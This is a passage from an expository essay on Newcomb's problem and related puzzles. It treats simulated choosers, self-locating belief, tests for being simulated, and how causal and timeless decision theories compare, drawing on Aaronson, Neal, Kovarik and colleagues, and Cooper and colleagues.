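The third policy is the tempting rule, except that each instance relies on the lamp instead of knowing whether it is simulated. The simulated instance sees "simulated" with probability q and takes one box, which adds q × $1,000,000 to the chooser's expected payoff. The actual instance sees "real" with probability q and takes both boxes, which adds q × $1,000. This policy beats always taking one box only if q × $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, so q must exceed 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

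A lamp that is right 99% of the time therefore isn't good enough. Following it yields an expected $990,990, which is $9,010 less than ignoring it and taking one box. Even a perfect lamp would add only $1,000. The threshold is this high because the closed box is worth so much more than the clear one. If the large prize were $10,000, a lamp that was right 91% of the time would be worth following.

The lamp's two possible mistakes also have very different costs. If it shows "real" in the simulated room, the chooser loses the million, whereas if it shows "simulated" in the real room, she loses only the extra $1,000. This leads to a more general condition, which applies to any sign she might see. A policy of taking both boxes on seeing the sign, compared with taking one, gains her

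$1,000 × P(sign | real room) − $1,000,000 × P(sign | simulated room).

The policy is worth adopting only if she is more than 1,000 times as likely to see the sign in the real room as in the simulated one. Even a rare sign can meet this condition. If a green light never comes on in the simulation but comes on in one out of ten real rooms, she should take both boxes when she sees it and one box otherwise, for an expected payoff of $1,000,100.

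Taking one box when simulated and both when real is a coherent rule, and it can be the best policy, but only for an agent with evidence of which instance it is. With these prizes, the evidence has to favour being real by more than 1,000 to 1. A reader's comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a blog post mainly about agents who know that the Predictor simulated some other program, suggests that an agent should take one box as long as there is any chance that it is the simulated one, and may take both if the Predictor gives it any way to tell. Both parts of this advice are slightly wrong. An agent can disregard a small enough chance of being simulated, since it can lose at most a million dollars, and a weak clue that it is real does not justify taking both boxes.

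### Choosing at random

If the computation is not deterministic, the two instances can choose differently given the same inputs. If each independently takes one box with probability p, the expected payoff is, as calculated earlier, $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, gets the same sum by adding up the pairs of choices. Both instances take one box with probability p², and both take two with probability (1 − p)². The pair that pays $1,001,000 and the pair that pays nothing are equally likely, each with probability p(1 − p).

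Randomising thus gives the chooser up to a one-in-four chance of the best result and an equal chance of the worst. Even a slight tendency to take both boxes lowers her expected winnings. If she takes one box with probability p = 0.999, she can expect $999,001, which is $999 less than if she always took one box.

If the copy reproduced her random numbers exactly, the two choices would always match, but the expected payoff for each value of p would be the same as if the choices were independent. This is because the million depends only on what the simulated instance does, and the $1,000 only on what the actual instance does. To do better than a one-boxer, she would have to be more likely to take one box in the simulation than in reality, which is impossible with a coin that has the same odds in both.

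One of Aaronson's readers argued that even an exact copy of a person would make different choices, because nature is random at the quantum level. Aaronson replied that the Predictor needs only the probability that the chooser will take one box, and can then fill the closed box with the same probability. He acknowledged that someone could still object that the Predictor could not learn the quantum state of the chooser's brain, because quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state.

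An unstable chooser is much like someone who tosses a coin. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes an Andy whose decision could flip if a few of his neurons fired differently, so that 70% of the simulated Andys choose one way and 30% the other. If the 70% take one box and the real Andy is equally unsteady, he can expect $700,300. Yudkowsky doubts that people who choose for good reasons are this sensitive to the temperature or the lighting. He adds that a philosopher who argues that tiny disturbances would defeat the Predictor probably has such strong opinions about Newcomb's problem that the Predictor could easily predict him.

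### Tests for being simulated

The chooser might look for her own evidence that she is not the simulation. Aaronson imagines someone who pinches himself to prove that he is real. His simulated double also pinches himself, feels the same pain and draws the same conclusion.

Aaronson also has a general reason to expect more elaborate tests to fail. A chooser can make her decision depend on anything she can think about. In his example, a man in front of the boxes remembers a counsellor at summer camp who scolded him for hiding candy bars. He counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this choice reliably, the Predictor has to reproduce the whole train of thought. If a chooser lets a test decide, the Predictor also has to simulate the test and any equipment it requires. One reader objected that a copy would have different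 surroundings. Aaronson answered that he was assuming a Predictor who could simulate the surroundings too.

People have proposed more ambitious tests than pinching. A program might compare the night sky with old star maps, or count how often cosmic rays flip bits in its memory and check the rate against past records. Newcomb's problem is usually set in a sealed room, which leaves little to observe. If the room has a window, the Predictor has to simulate the view and any records the chooser consults, but it controls what the records contain, so it can make them match the view.

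The chooser also cannot tell whether she is simulated by attempting a very hard calculation. If she factors a very large number in her head, a faithful copy goes through the same steps and finds the same factors. Timing herself does not help, because when the simulation slows down, the simulated clock slows down too. If the Predictor's computer cannot finish the calculation, the simulation produces no forecast and the problem is no longer Newcomb's.

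The factors would be useful evidence if they came from outside. They are hard to find but easy to check, so a friend who knew them could send them to the chooser in a message that the Predictor could not forge. The chooser would then have an input that her copy could not have had. This test works because it violates the assumption that both instances receive the same input.

The Predictor might stop the simulation after a time limit, such as an hour. If it gives the actual chooser longer than that, she can tell she is real once the hour has passed. But by then she has gone an hour without choosing, and her copy will have done the same. She profits from waiting only if the Predictor fills the box when a copy runs out of time.

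Most of these tests look for flaws in the simulation, which limits their value even when the simulation is imperfect. If the chooser finds a flaw, she learns that she is simulated and takes one box, as she would have done without the test. The test changes her choice only if she finds no flaw and takes both boxes. Suppose the test exposes 99% of simulated rooms and never raises a false alarm in a real one. Taking both boxes after a clean result then has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $991,000. This is less than the $1,000,000 she would get by always taking one box, so she should skip the test and do that. The test becomes useful only if fewer than one simulation in 1,000 would pass it.

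### Does the Predictor lie to the copy?

Writers often describe the Predictor as completely truthful, but a copy like Andy's hears that the closed box is ready before it is. Some people object that the Predictor is therefore lying to the copy, and that the argument for taking one box works only because the copy believes the lie.

The chooser cannot use the announcement to tell which instance she is, because her copy hears it too, and for the copy it is false. She might conclude that she is real because the Predictor never says anything false, it has said the boxes are ready, and they would not be ready if she were the copy. Her copy would reason the same way and be wrong.

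The argument for taking one box does not need the lie, however. The Predictor could say, "Either I am simulating you to forecast your choice, or this is real and I have already made my forecast." That is true whichever instance hears it. Both instances still receive the same input and make the same choice, so taking one box still earns $1,000,000 and taking both earns $1,000. The argument assumes that the chooser cares only about the money in the real account. Aaronson made the same assumption when a reader suggested that a simulator could decide what was in the boxes after the choice. He replied that even a simulated chooser is trying to maximise the real person's earnings, and that the simulated boxes must behave like ordinary boxes as far as she can tell.

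Suppose instead that the Predictor tells the chooser that she is real and that the simulation is over. If her copy heard this too, the Predictor lied to it. If the copy did not hear it, the two instances had different inputs, and hearing the statement proves that she is real. A chooser who knows this can take both boxes if she hears the statement and one box if she doesn't. She then collects $1,001,000, and the Predictor's forecast is wrong because it simulated her without the statement. A Predictor that relies on simulation therefore cannot tell her that she is real without either lying to her copy or mispredicting her choice.

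A further difficulty arises if the Predictor must also be honest with the simulated agent. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the Predictor announces that it ran a simulation of "this problem" before the agent came in. If the simulated agent faced the same problem, it heard the same announcement. For that announcement to be true, a second simulation must have run inside the first, a third inside the second, and so on without end, as some of the post's readers noticed.

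### Simulations inside simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a chain of this kind that does end. Its main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are two computer programs, and a device can simulate their game and show them the result before they choose.

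In the simplest version, the device simulates the game once and the simulated programs have no device of their own. This does not help the programs cooperate. A program that has just been shown a simulation must be real, so it has nothing to lose by defecting. The real programs therefore defect whatever the simulated ones chose. Mutual defection remains the only *equilibrium* outcome, meaning the only outcome of strategies where neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

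The programs do better if the simulated programs have the device too. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, each attempt to run one fails with a small probability, say 1%. When an attempt fails, the pair that made it chooses without having watched anything. The pair one level up sees those choices and chooses next, and so on up to the real pair. Each pair sees the choices of every pair below it, but only the real pair's choices earn anything.

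A program can count the simulations below it but not the levels above it. Programs at different levels therefore have different inputs, and a policy can make them act differently. For example, a program could defect whenever the number of simulations below it is a multiple of ten. But it cannot adopt a policy of defecting only when it is real, because any count it gets could also occur in a simulation. As with the coloured walls, the difference in input doesn't help an agent who does not know what it indicates.

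Let p be the probability that an attempt to run a simulation succeeds, here 0.99. Kovarik and colleagues prove that however many simulations a program sees, it should assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below reality. The probability that it is real (n = 0) is therefore 1 − p, or 1%. Most of the rival methods for forming beliefs about which instance one is (self-locating beliefs) agree on these probabilities.

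Suppose both programs cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in some simulation below, in which case they defect. The payoffs are those of the programming contest described earlier: 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 6 for a lone defector. A program that cooperates has an expected payoff of 5. A program that defects gets 6 in the 1% of cases in which it is real. In the other 99%, the programs above see the defection and defect in turn, so the real pair get 1 each. The average for defecting is 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.05, so cooperating is better. With these payoffs, it stays better as long as p is above 0.2.

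The general theorem is that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The simulation game has exactly k levels below reality with probability pᵏ(1 − p). In an infinitely repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before, the round after the first k has this same weight. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

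Known results about repeated games apply here, including the *folk theorem*. If p is close enough to 1, any achievable payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These equilibria include steady cooperation and arrangements in which one program forces the other to accept a poor deal. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

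A reliable sign of being real would destroy the cooperation. Suppose everyone knows that the device can run at most ten simulations. A program that sees ten below it knows it is real, so it defects. A program that sees nine then knows its choice cannot influence the pair above, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at every lower level.

The programs cooperate because the other player may be watching and may retaliate. A follower of CDT can accept that reason, so the result is not an argument for TDT. The result depends on the assumption that the programs can't tell simulation from reality, and Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections to it. One is that an indistinguishable simulation is impossible in principle, perhaps because a simulated mind would lack real consciousness and a conscious agent could notice the difference. They leave that question open for humans. But a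 program perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and in principle a simulator can supply the same stream.

They take more seriously the objection that a capable agent could always find an experiment that exposes the simulation in practice. In their example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give generously to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that reads the results of the nested simulations and returns an amount. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so as long as Cecile's computer is secure, neither can detect whether its output will move real money. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build replicas of the banks' systems that the programs could not distinguish from the originals.

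## Believing that you may be the simulation: the causal route to one box

If no test can show the chooser whether she is the simulated instance or the actual one, she should not be certain that she is the actual one. The causal argument for taking both boxes is that her choice can't affect the closed box because the Predictor has already filled it, but this is true only if she is the actual instance. The simulated instance chooses before the Predictor fills the box, and its choice is an ordinary cause of what goes in. Several writers have concluded that a follower of CDT who takes seriously the possibility that she is the simulated instance will take one box, without needing a new rule about computations and their outputs.

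### What each instance can affect

A self-locating belief can be about a place or a time as well as an instance. A traveller who wakes in a hotel room may know her whole itinerary but not whether it is Tuesday or Wednesday. Similarly, the chooser may know that there is one simulated room and one real room but not which one she is in. The table, adapted from Neal, shows what the real chooser receives in each of the four situations the deliberating chooser might be in.

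| | She is real; the simulation took one box | She is real; the simulation took both | She is simulated; the real chooser will take one box | She is simulated; the real chooser will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

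Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if she is real, and taking one box is better by $1,000,000 if she is simulated. The dominance argument therefore fails, and she has to weigh the two possibilities. Let c be the probability she gives to being the simulated instance. Her expected gain from taking one box is

c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000.

If c is 1/2, the gain is $499,500. The two terms are equal when c is 1/1001, so she should take one box if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is the simulation.

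She doesn't need an opinion about what the other instance does, because the gain is the same in both columns of each pair. The blog post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* proposes a longer calculation, in which the chooser gives equal probabilities to the other instance's two choices. On those assumptions, one box has an expected value of $750,250 and both boxes $250,750, so the difference is again $499,500.

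The break-even point matches the condition found earlier for a lamp that displays "real" or "simulated". Suppose the chooser starts with c = 1/2 and the lamp shows "real". If the lamp is right with probability q, her credence in being simulated falls to 1 − q. This is below the break-even point of 1/1,001 only when q is above 1,000/1,001, which is also the condition under which following the lamp is the best policy. In this problem, a CDT follower who updates her self-locating beliefs acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act.

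These sums assume that a simulated chooser wants the real one to be paid.

### From Aaronson's post to Neal's analysis

Aaronson offered the argument in 2005 as a way to take the million without believing that the future affects the past. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, a Predictor that is never wrong about you contains another you, so you cannot know whether you are standing in front of the boxes or running inside the Predictor.

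Aaronson supported the definition with the example of the man who lets a memory of summer camp decide. Because a choice can depend on any memory, he called predicting it "you-complete", meaning as hard as predicting anything else about you. One reader replied that the Predictor has to forecast only one decision, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. The reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor could just check whether the chooser knew it and accepted it.

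Aaronson answered that the Predictor must be able to reproduce whatever the choice *might* be sensitive to. His argument therefore depends on who is choosing. If she hesitates and consults her memories, perhaps only something very like her could predict her choice. But if she settled the question years ago, a single fact about her may be enough to predict it, which leaves much less reason to think that the Predictor contains a second person wondering what to do.

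Neal gave the same basic argument in a 2006 paper on anthropic reasoning, the study of how people should reason from the fact that they exist and make the observations they do, and he develops it in more detail in his 2026 analysis. He assumes a *functionalist* view of the mind, on which anything that processes information as a person does has a person's experiences. On this view, a detailed simulation of the chooser is conscious and cannot tell from its thoughts that it is a simulation. Neal accepts that someone might instead think a simulation would have no experiences. A chooser who was sure of that would know from her own experience that she was real, and he thinks she should treat the simulation like any other statistical evidence and take both boxes.

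A stricter objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser is supposed to know that the Predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal replies that anyone who insists on this condition must give up near-perfect prediction, since he thinks only a simulation of people's thoughts could achieve it. Either way, he argues, one familiar argument for EDT loses its force. Many people feel drawn to one box when the Predictor is almost never wrong, but in the only cases where he thinks such accuracy is possible, a follower of CDT also takes one box.

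Some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that the argument involves backward causation, which CDT rules out. But the simulation chooses before the Predictor fills the boxes, so every cause comes before its effect. The chooser is unusual in not knowing where in the sequence she is, which a commenter compared to milder kinds of ignorance. For example, a woman might know from family stories that she is descended from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Her ignorance gives her no reason to abandon causal reasoning.

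### How likely is she to be the simulation?

The value c = 1/2 seems natural when there is exactly one simulated chooser and one real one. A value is harder to choose when the Predictor might not run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues raise this question with their Predictor that is right 75% of the time. Suppose it tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the closed box or leaves it empty at random. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This gives the required accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

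A chooser in front of the boxes might be in any of three positions: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Her problem has the same structure as *Sleeping Beauty*, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, she must say how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

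*Halfers* answer 1/2. Beauty knew that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking tells her nothing about the coin. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Applied to the boxes, the two rules give these figures:

| | Real, heads | Real, tails | Simulated, tails | Expected gain from one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
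| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

Both rules lead a follower of CDT to take one box, but only thirding is consistent with the value of the policy as a whole. By the earlier figures for this Predictor, the policy of taking one box is worth $499,000 more than the policy of taking both. There is one instance after heads and two after tails, so the expected number of instances is 1.5. Multiplying the thirder's gain of about $332,667 by 1.5 gives $499,000, but doing the same with the halfer's gain gives only $373,875.

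The thirder's figure fits because a follower of CDT considers only what this one instance's act would bring about. To recover the value of a policy, she has to add up the effects of all the instances that follow it, each weighted by how often it occurs. The simulated instance occurs half the time and its choice is worth $1,000,000, while the actual instance always occurs and its choice costs $1,000, so the sum is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,000. Thirding uses the same weights, divided by 1.5 so that they add up to 1.

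With other prizes, the two rules can lead to different choices. If the large prize is $2,500, one-boxing is worth $1,875 in advance and two-boxing is worth $1,625. A thirder expects to gain about $167 by taking only one box, and so does that. A halfer expects to lose $125 by taking only one box (1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125), and so takes both.

Thirding also reproduces the threshold that Lewis found for EDT. Suppose the Predictor runs a simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. Its forecasts are right with probability (1 + s)/2, and a thirder assigns probability s/(1 + s) to being simulated. That probability exceeds 1/1,001 when s exceeds 1/1,000, which corresponds to a Predictor accuracy of 0.5005. A halfer who follows CDT switches to one box only at an accuracy of about 0.501.

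These results are a good reason to combine CDT with thirding, but they do not settle what Beauty should believe. A halfer can reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, whether or not they lead to the most profitable policy. Cooper and colleagues instead start with a policy already known to be best and look for reasonable beliefs that would justify it.

### One effect at a time

The causal route and TDT lead to the same choice in the basic problem, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the mechanisms differ. On the causal route, the chooser affects only the forecast or only the real boxes, depending on which instance she is. She treats the other instance as a separate person whose choice she can't influence. A follower of TDT supposes that her computation has a different output, which changes both the forecast and the real choice.

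A follower of TDT compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, a difference of $999,000. A follower of CDT with c = 1/2 finds a gain of $499,500, half as much. Neal explains that the smaller figure is the gain from one instance's choice. If both instances take one box, the two gains add up to $999,000.

Neal also compares his causal figure with EDT when the simulation is imperfect. Let R be the probability that the two instances choose alike. A follower of EDT who doesn't know which instance she is expects to gain R × $999,000 by taking one box, because her choice is evidence about the other instance's. At R = 0.6 that is $599,400. The causal gain is $499,500 whatever R is, since it doesn't depend on what the other instance does. It would shrink only if the agent thought it less likely that she was the simulation.

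That makes the causal route vulnerable to mistakes about self-location. Suppose a chooser trusts the pinch test and becomes convinced that she is real. If she follows CDT, she takes both boxes. Her simulated instance does the same, so she leaves with $1,000. If she follows TDT, the conviction does no harm, because she still believes that the Predictor ran her computation and therefore still takes one box. TDT requires her to know what depends on her computation, but she doesn't need to know whether she is the real or the simulated instance.

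### When the Predictor runs several simulations

A Predictor that cannot measure a brain perfectly might fill in the missing details at random, run the simulation several times and go by the majority. Neal considers three simulations of a chooser who randomises deliberately. Every instance, simulated or real, independently takes one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

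q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real chooser's expected payoff is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

With a single simulation, the best value of p is 1. With three, it is about 0.99983, so the chooser takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. This adds about 17 cents to her expected payoff. Because the prediction follows the majority of the simulations, she loses the million only if at least two of the three take both boxes, a risk that lowers her expected payoff by about 8 cents. She therefore expects about 8 cents more than the $1,000,000 she would get by always taking one box.

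Neal checks that the chooser would still accept this policy while deliberating. There are now four instances, so she gives probability 3/4 to being simulated. If she is, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her expected gain from taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at the same p of about 0.99983. The policy is stable because she would prefer to take both boxes if she expected her instances to take one box more often than that, and would prefer to take one if she expected them to do so slightly less often.

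The eight cents matter only as a proof of principle. Neal thinks the result refutes the idea that the simulated and real choosers are one person who must always make the same choice. It does show that their *acts* can differ. But all four instances still follow the same policy, with the same p, and the policy is best because they all follow it. A TDT agent whose computation outputs a probability could also choose this policy.

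Under Neal's formula, the expected gain from taking one box is −$250 if p is 0. A follower of CDT who is certain that her other instances will all take both boxes will therefore take both herself, since one simulation that takes one box cannot change the majority. Every instance reasons this way, so the real chooser gets only $1,000. She would take one box if she expected the others to do so even once in 5,000 times. A follower of TDT always avoids this outcome, because she compares what happens if all her instances take one box with what happens if they all take both.

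### Can simulations stand in for every kind of dependence?

In Newcomb's problem, it is fairly easy to imagine that the forecast comes from a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider, more generally, problems in which other parts of the world, called *dependants*, behave differently according to the agent's policy. A *dependence function* specifies how a dependant behaves for each possible policy. They ask whether a follower of CDT can always find self-locating beliefs that support the ex ante optimal policy.

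Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, with one complication. The jailers wake Theodora twice and give her a drug that stops her remembering the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by defecting. Whatever Dorothea does, she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

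F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

The formula is exactly what a simulator would produce, though no one in this story is simulated. Suppose that on each waking Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. She would cooperate with probability F(p). Over two wakings, there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's place would assign probability 6/7 to being one of the simulations and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

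With these beliefs, the ex ante optimal policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, is *ratifiable* under CDT. This means that if Dorothea expects to follow it, she sees no advantage in acting differently on this occasion. Unfortunately, always defecting is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available. The expected payoffs are about 2.19 for the best policy, 2.08 for always defecting and 1.68 for the worst.

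The worst policy is ratifiable because a CDT agent considers only the effect of a small change to its policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy is ratifiable exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise its ex ante payoff, to a first approximation. The best policy always passes this test, but so does a policy at a minimum where the payoff curve is flat. In the basic Newcomb problem, the payoff rises steadily with the probability of taking one box, so only one-boxing passes. In more complicated problems, self-locating beliefs make the best policy permissible but do not lead the agent to it.

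A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function only if it can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the different acts, without negative coefficients. For example, they can't reproduce 4p(1 − p), which requires the dependant to cooperate for certain when the agent cooperates half the time, and never when the agent always defects. If the agent always defects, every simulation defects, so the dependant must respond to that result by defecting. But if the agent cooperates half the time, every simulation might still defect, so the dependant can't be certain to cooperate.

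In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates on both wakings as often as the drugged Dorothea cooperates. The dependence function contains a square root, so it is not a polynomial, and no finite set of simulations matches it exactly. Cooper and colleagues show that a growing number of simulations can approximate any continuous dependence function, and that the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the original problem.

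They also propose a rule that needs no simulations, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*. It weights the agent's credence in being each dependant by how strongly that dependant's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. In the second version of the story, one permissible choice of weights gives Dorothea probability 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora on one of her wakings. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on both wakings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates, as the ex ante optimal policy requires. The rule works whenever the dependence function has a well-defined slope everywhere.

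These numbers are hard to regard as Dorothea's real opinion about who she is, because many other weights would work equally well. Even in the first version, she could suppose that Theodora runs four simulations on each waking and ignores one, which would raise her credence in being simulated from 6/7 to 8/9 without changing which policies are ratifiable. The generalised rule is better understood as a way to express a policy's value in terms of self-locating belief. That is a substantial mathematical result, but it gives less support to the original idea that the chooser might *really* be the simulation.

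The method fails when a tiny change in policy abruptly changes the outcome. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine, which the Predictor poisoned if it foresaw any chance at all that she would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects never to drink also expects the wine to be good. If she is real, she would gain 1 by drinking. If she is the Predictor's forecast, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. She therefore prefers to drink as long as she gives any credence to being real.

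Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can avoid this result. They call a theory reasonable if an agent who follows it gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, believes that such a copy's act responds to her own, and gives no credence to situations that her policy rules out. A follower of TDT avoids the result by not drinking the wine, because if her computation's output were "drink", the Predictor would have foreseen it and poisoned the wine.

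### Finding the copies

The causal route requires the agent to decide which things in the world she might be. In the basic problem, she is told that there is a simulation. An agent who isn't told would need a procedure for recognising her own copies, and nobody has given one. It is unclear whether a crude simulation, an encrypted one that nobody can read, or a Predictor that deduces her choice without running anything would count as a copy.

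Under Aaronson's definition, anything that can predict the agent counts as her. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest that if the agent believes something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as an exact copy, whatever it is made of. They also warn against a narrower test. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wore differently coloured shoes, and each gave credence only to being someone who saw shoes of her own colour, CDT could fail to support the best policy. For CDT to support it, each twin would have to give some credence to being the other, even though she can see from her shoes that she is not.

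Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, runs one conscious program or two. For a thirder, the answer changes the probability of being simulated. Miscounting the instances need not change her choice, however, as long as she is right about what each one affects. Suppose the Predictor runs two simulations and ignores the second. A thirder then gives probability 1/3 to each of the three positions, and her act has no effect in one of them. Her gain from taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 1/3 × $1,000, or $333,000. Over three instances, the total is again $999,000.

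Followers of TDT face a similar difficulty, because they must decide which events are downstream of the logical node. But TDT requires a general account of how to reason about computations whose results one doesn't know, which any agent with limited time needs anyway, for example to decide whether searching for a faster algorithm is worth the effort. CDT would need an extra procedure for recognising oneself in the world, and would need it only for problems like these.

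### When copies' choices are not independent

Another objection is that reasoning about one's location can go wrong when several instances follow the same policy. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man must take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. Before he sets out, he calculates that his best policy is to drive on at each exit with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

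He then reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second two times in three, so thirding gives him probability 3/5 of being at the first and 2/5 of being at the second. Suppose he now looks for the best policy again, keeping these probabilities fixed and assuming that any change will apply at both exits. He will conclude that he should drive on with probability 1/3. Evaluated before he sets out, that policy is worth 1, which is less than his original plan was worth.

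His mistake is to count the link between the two choices twice, once when he weights the exits by how often he reaches them and again when he changes both choices together. A follower of CDT avoids this by changing only the choice in front of him. If he is at the first exit, driving on gains him 2, given how he will choose at the next one. If he is at the second, driving on loses him 3. His expected gain from driving on is 3/5 × 2 − 2/5 × 3 = 0, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that when all the choosers are exact copies, thirding and CDT together always permit the ex ante optimal policy.

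The proof assumes that the copies randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show what happens if they can't, using a case in which an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. The Predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did *not* take. If the simulation took neither, the Predictor chose a box at random. If the two instances can toss separate coins, each should pick a box at random. The real agent then finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

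If their coins always match, she will always buy the empty box, so the best policy is to buy neither. But an agent who expects to buy neither believes that the $3 is in one of the boxes at random. She therefore expects buying a box to gain her 50 cents if she is real and to make no difference if she is simulated, so she buys one. She does this however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated, unless she is certain of it. The objection therefore succeeds in this problem but not in Newcomb's, where each instance's choice has the same effect whatever the other does.

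### What the simulation is for

A chooser who is confident that she may be simulated still needs to know what the simulator will do with the result. The room, the boxes and the announcement are all part of the simulation, so they are weak evidence about the world outside it. The simulator might fill a real box only if she takes *both* boxes, or there might be no real chooser. Neal sets aside the possibility that the scenario is unreal and nobody will be paid, but he admits that it would be a major concern for anyone actually in this position.

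Suppose the chooser gives probability 0.5 to being real, 0.3 to being in an ordinary simulation, and 0.2 to being in one with the reversed rule. Her expected gain from taking one box is (0.3 − 0.2) × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $99,500. If she thought the two kinds of simulation equally likely, she would expect to lose $500 by taking one box. To expect a gain, she only needs to believe that the ordinary rule is slightly more likely than the reversed one. The announcement she has heard gives her some reason to believe this, since real choosers sometimes hear such announcements from Predictors who mean them, while a simulator with the reversed rule would have to describe one game and run another.

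The description of a philosophical puzzle specifies what the Predictor does with its forecast, so the chooser doesn't have to guess. Outside a puzzle, TDT doesn't remove the need to guess. If some simulators use the reversed rule, the output of the chooser's computation determines their forecasts too, so she has to guess how many of them there are.

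## Whose payoff counts when the simulation has interests of its own

The causal argument for taking one box depends on what a simulated chooser wants. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in another person's closed box, so she has a reason to do it only if she cares about that person's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* states the assumption that she does care and concedes that it may be a "failure point". Without this assumption, a follower of CDT usually takes both boxes. A follower of TDT usually still takes one, but she has to decide whose payoff she is trying to raise.

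### Goals about the world and goals about "me"

A chooser might want the person who walked into the examination room to end the day rich. This goal is about the world, and its content is the same in every instance of her. Or she might want to end the day rich *herself*. Her simulated instance has the same thought, but its "myself" refers to a different being. A goal about the world assigns a number to each complete history of the world, while a self-centred goal assigns a number to each pair of a history and a person in it, because one history can be good for the real chooser and bad for the simulated one.

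People with goals about the world can still be selfish in the ordinary sense. *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, a blog post on Sleeping Beauty, describes a woman who would rather eat a chocolate bar than let Snow White have it, but doesn't mind whether she or her copy gets it. In the problem the post considers, she makes the same decision as a complete altruist. The causal argument for taking one box works even if the agent cares only about herself and her copies, as this woman does.

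Cooper and colleagues assume that the agent's utility depends only on the outcome and not on who she turns out to be, which gives everyone she might be the same goal. This has an odd effect in their example of the imprisoned twins. With one permissible set of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 5/6 to being her sister Theodora, who is self-interested and has different payoffs, yet Dorothea still judges every outcome by what Dorothea receives. Someone who thought she was probably Theodora would have no obvious reason to do that.

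### A self-centred simulation in Newcomb's problem

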